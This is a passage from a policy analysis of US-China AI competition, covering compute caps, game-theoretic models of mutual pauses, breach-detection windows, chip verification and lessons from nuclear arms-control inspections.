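A partial slowdown could gain the United States as much time as a full stop. Suppose the United States leads by six months and China now advances at the same speed, with half its progress coming from its own work and half from copying. If the United States stopped, China would continue at half speed and draw level after 12 months, as in the Project's estimate. If the United States slowed to half speed, China would slow to three quarters of its present speed and draw level after 24 months. The United States would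 have taken those 24 months to make 12 months' worth of progress, so it would again have gained a year.

In this example, the United States gains twelve months however much it slows down, and its pace affects only how those months are spread out. If China copied nothing, the United States would gain six months. The dispute is therefore largely about how much China copies, and the Project does not show how it arrived at its estimate of one year. Gaining the full year would also use up the entire US lead. Long before the lead ran out, the two rivals would be similar in strength and have less time to respond to each other's breaches.

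The Project also replies that the United States could speed up again if China came too close, and that China might slow down as well, since it has its own reasons to want safe AI. The first reply assumes that American officials would notice in time. The second is optimistic but not absurd.

American companies can't yet keep a determined state out of their computers, so the Project thinks that if they raced to superhuman AI, China could obtain the result almost at once. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States further ahead when it mattered. But better security would also slow China without any cap, and a critic could fairly ask for that first. If it worked, the case for a domestic cap would be weaker in one respect, because China could no longer copy American models and so would lose less when American companies slowed down.

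### Whether caps protect incumbents

Critics of domestic caps also distrust the companies that ask for them. The Trump administration criticized an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", and the same charge could apply to a cap.

How much a cap would protect the leaders depends on its design. Limiting growth to 20% a year would protect them strongly, since a company with 100,000 chips would need more than twelve years to reach the million that a leader has today. Permits based on past use would have a similar effect. An equal ceiling for every company would work against the leaders, because only the largest companies would have to shrink.

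A limit on research's share of compute falls somewhere between. An established developer can use its other chips to serve paying customers, but a newcomer has none until it builds a good model. Under a 15% limit, a newcomer with 10,000 chips could use only 1,500 for research. California's proposed law avoids this by exempting companies that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research, but a challenger would come under the limit just as it became a serious competitor.

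Newcomers would still be able to find chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share may grow substantially within a few years. A cap that bound only those developers would free some capacity for others to rent.

Protecting incumbents could slow the race, because adding rivals makes the race worse in most of the formal models. But weaker competition would hurt customers, and a few companies would gain more power over a technology that many people already fear. These are good reasons to prefer an equal ceiling or a limit on research to a growth cap, and to set an end date for any cap that favours the companies already ahead.

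### When stopping serves a state's own interest

Some theorists think unequal states could stop racing out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses takes full precautions. If one state pauses, the other improves its odds of winning by racing.

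A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it is worth nothing if W = 1. A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If it expects its rival to race, it should pause only if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here s is the chance that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe (0.85), and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take.

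With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these results for equal rivals and for a leader that would win five times in six, as in the example with 10 and 2 units:

| Rivals | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | C below 2.3 | C from 2.3 to 3.3 | Never | C above 3.3 |
| Equal | C below 1.6 | Never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |

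The laggard is harder to persuade to pause because it would probably lose if both were careful. An equal cap that removed the leader's advantage could therefore make a mutual pause more or less likely. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, equality makes a mutual pause possible where it wasn't before. If a catastrophe is five times as bad, unequal rivals would pause anyway, while equal ones would pause only if they trusted each other.

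More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes a pause easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, the limits for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less sure that it would win a race. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers these limits.

A pause in this model is milder than a real moratorium, which would offer no prize while it lasted. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence and takes the prize, but does so safely. The model therefore compares careful development with reckless development. It also assumes that the states choose only once and that the chance of catastrophe after a pause is zero. Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

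Leaders' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing public opinion, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. Much of this evidence predates the present American administration. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

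Such a difference need not prevent a pause. Suppose China's leaders thought a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good, while America's leaders thought it would be about as bad as victory would be good. If the United States were well ahead, the same formulas imply that each country would do whatever it expected the other to do, whether that was pausing or racing.

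## Detecting a breach in time to answer it

Two governments that both prefer a pause may still refuse one, because each has to consider what happens if the other cheats. If one does, the other has to notice, satisfy itself that the evidence is sound and get its own developers working again before the cheater pulls ahead. Suppose pulling ahead takes 12 months. Inspectors who find the breach after eight months leave four for deciding and restarting, which may be enough. If they find it after 13 months, even sound evidence comes too late.

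### When the leader stops alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this window for a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and it copies faster when there is more to copy. If the leader stops, copying slows as the gap closes, and the follower has to do most of the last stretch by itself. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

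T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months,

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

Gan chose the values so that the follower needs 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, the follower needs 12 months only if copying supplies 81% of its progress at the start, a share nobody has measured.

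A leader that uses those 12 months for safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophe in either country from 80% to 29%, but it restarts with no lead. A leader that develops very slowly instead of stopping can also lose its lead. Under the common rule in Gan's model of competing companies, which sets capability research at 0.06% of compute, a foreign follower would overtake after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead indefinitely, the leader has to use about 0.86% of its compute for capability research.

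Some domestic rules raise the total risk when a foreign rival keeps racing. Gan tests a rule that makes researchers use a model several months old, similar to the waiting periods Amodei proposes. If nobody else is developing AI, the rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's AI from 75% to 68%, but if a follower is racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most towards the end, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same level with less safety knowledge. Keeping the leader's shares fixed at 5% for capability research and 25% for safety would lower the total risk to 41%.

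These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final level of capability. If the follower's development stays dangerous after that, the leader's 12-month pause still leaves a 94% risk.

### How the window shrinks during a pause

When both countries pause, neither loses ground. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the total risk to about 7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%, again if the first arrival ends the danger. But both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so the compute the follower could use for a breakout grows every month, while its models stay six months behind.

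| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter it (per month) | Can the agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.7% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 6.7% | No |

The detection rates are low because inspectors don't have to catch every cheater. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds in time. A cheater that succeeds therefore gains 0.7, while one whose rival finds out in time loses 1.5, because the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 32% chance of catching it within the window. The shorter the window, the faster they have to work:

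detection rate needed = 0.383 ÷ (length of the window in months).

The 0.383 comes from the three payoffs. Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, because each gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys a detection rate of about 5.6% a month, which is enough to deter cheating if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's window falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring needed.

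| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has to match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so both countries gain more from keeping it. They then have less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, although the follower's technical ability to break out stays the same.

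Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan also simplifies the leader's temptation to break out by assuming that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may hold only until month 12.4. However, chip sales have been doubling every nine months rather than every six, which would slow the whole process.

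Deterrence in this model is also weaker than most governments would want. At a 32% chance of detection, a country that broke out would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for at Gan's price.

The threat to restart the race must also be believable. If a renewed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that catches the follower cheating would do better to stay paused, and the follower knows it. When Gan includes that risk in the game, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, safety research has not yet made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable.

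For the shrinking window to be a serious problem, the follower must also be able to do something decisive with a temporary lead. In Gan's example, a follower that breaks out on the first day and meets no response for three years passes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final level first.

### What a cap on chips would change

The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so the model implies that freezing both countries' stocks of compute would remove this cause. This is an inference, since Gan assumes that compute grows and doesn't study a freeze. With growth set to zero in Gan's equations, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up instead of 12, and would still need 15 months two years later. A cap on compute stocks could therefore make a pause on research last longer, though it wouldn't stop any research by itself.

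Equal caps would shorten the window for detecting and answering a breach. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind and relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's price the agreement couldn't start. At half that price it could start, but by Gan's formula, growing compute would end it after about five months. If the two developers' compute stocks were both equal and frozen, the follower would always need about 5.1 months to catch up, which is long enough for the agreement to hold at the lower price.

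Countries with equal models as well as equal compute would have even less room, because any secret progress would put the cheater ahead. How long the agreement can last then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a cheater needs the equivalent of 12 months' progress at full speed, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't start at Gan's price.

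A small breach gives less advantage under a stock cap without a pause than it does during a pause. Suppose two equally advanced rivals each hold a million H100-equivalents and use 450,000 of them for capability research. One secretly adds 100,000 chips and uses them all for research. By Greenblatt's formula, it would progress about 9% faster with the same researchers and need more than five years to build a six-month lead. If AI agents did all the research and their output grew in proportion to the chips, it would still need more than two years. The lead grows slowly because the honest side keeps advancing too, whereas during a pause the honest side stands still and all of the cheater's progress adds to its lead. Inspectors would therefore have years to find the extra chips, which would draw 140 megawatts. However, both sides would keep racing with the chips they have.

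Plan A would let compute grow while governments hold back AI research. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year without this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed three days to confirm a breach could be too late.

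Forethought leans towards capping compute first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better methods. If this went badly, they could still build more compute, whereas a government that had let compute grow would struggle to have it dismantled. But better methods leak to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Progress through compute may also be safer, because developers could use large models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is better overall.

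### Counting chips and checking their use

To verify a stock cap, inspectors have to confirm the chips a country declares and look for any it hasn't. MIRI's draft agreement sets out one way to do both, although its limits apply mainly to training. Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. It would hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since otherwise a country could report 10,000 chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

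Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If the factories' records showed that 500,000 chips went to a country and inspectors found 470,000 there, the country would have to account for the other 30,000. The coalition could limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that nobody could build up a large stock and then withdraw. This limit would work much like a growth cap.

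Some methods of detecting a breach need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors with access to a data centre could start counting its chips immediately and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

Undeclared chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Plan A's designers estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's contributors. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5% there would be about 30,000.

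At full speed, 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that to train. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate depends on its assumptions about training methods.

Checking a cap on research or on training runs takes much closer inspection than counting chips. Scher and colleagues suggest measuring power, heat and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also make operators connect their chips with slower cables, since training currently needs much faster connections than serving customers does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Chips that could securely report their own use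 would make this easier, but Scher and colleagues think developing them could take two to five years.

The equipment may not be very expensive. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later costs would be perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that many of the essential systems don't exist yet, as the AI Futures Project concedes. A country could sign an agreement to count chips now, but a credible check on research would have to wait until engineers build the systems it needs.

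### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for more than fifty years. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system for verifying each of three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. This record is limited evidence, because each system has faced at most a few known attempts at a serious violation, and the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

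The earlier, weaker inspection systems did fail. Inspectors enforcing the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons concentrated on the sites that countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while it was under inspection. Governments then gave inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones in this way.

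Building a bomb is slow enough that, despite those mistakes, other governments discovered each secret programme, or the country abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. With a response window of seven months, AI inspectors who miss a breach at first might not find it in time.

Baker is still cautiously optimistic. If engineers develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their data, and governments set up a limited system early, checking an AI treaty should be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, also concludes that research now could reduce the costs and security worries of later agreements. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to check compliance. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September would be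 an obvious place for this work.

### What inspections give away

Rivals may reject inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement, because the same inspections can put the inspected side in danger. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. Suppose a country promises to keep no more than 20 mobile missile launchers. Its rival can be certain of this only by finding all of them, and once it has found them it can also bomb them.

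A count of commercial data centres passes this test fairly well, since companies already announce many of them. Military and intelligence clusters are more sensitive. Still, Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both countries also had missiles on submarines, whose positions they kept secret, while a country whose largest data centres were all listed would have no such hidden reserve.

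Checks on how chips are used are more dangerous for the host, because an inspector who gets into a developer's computers might copy its best model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes equipment that would reveal only what both sides had agreed in advance. No confidential data would leave the building, even in encrypted form. The design has not yet been tested against attackers in a laboratory. Friedman objects that each side would still have to trust the equipment, the inspectors and its rival's promise not to use them for spying.

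Scher and colleagues would allow lighter physical inspections at sensitive sites and use more automatic monitoring instead. This would make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but a government planning a breakout would probably carry it out at one of those sites.

Plan A uses the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Under mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in a place that China could easily attack, such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted messages. A country that detected a breach could destroy the cheater's compute within hours.

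Forethought doubts that China would respond in time if the United States cheated. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China would lose a large part of its economy, while the Americans might already have copied their new model to somewhere safe. China's leaders might well spend a few days deciding, and with that much compute in the world, a few days could be too long.

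A government that found a breach of a simple stock cap would have an easier decision. If its rival had hidden 100,000 chips, it could respond within days by moving the same number of its own from serving customers to research, without having to attack anyone.
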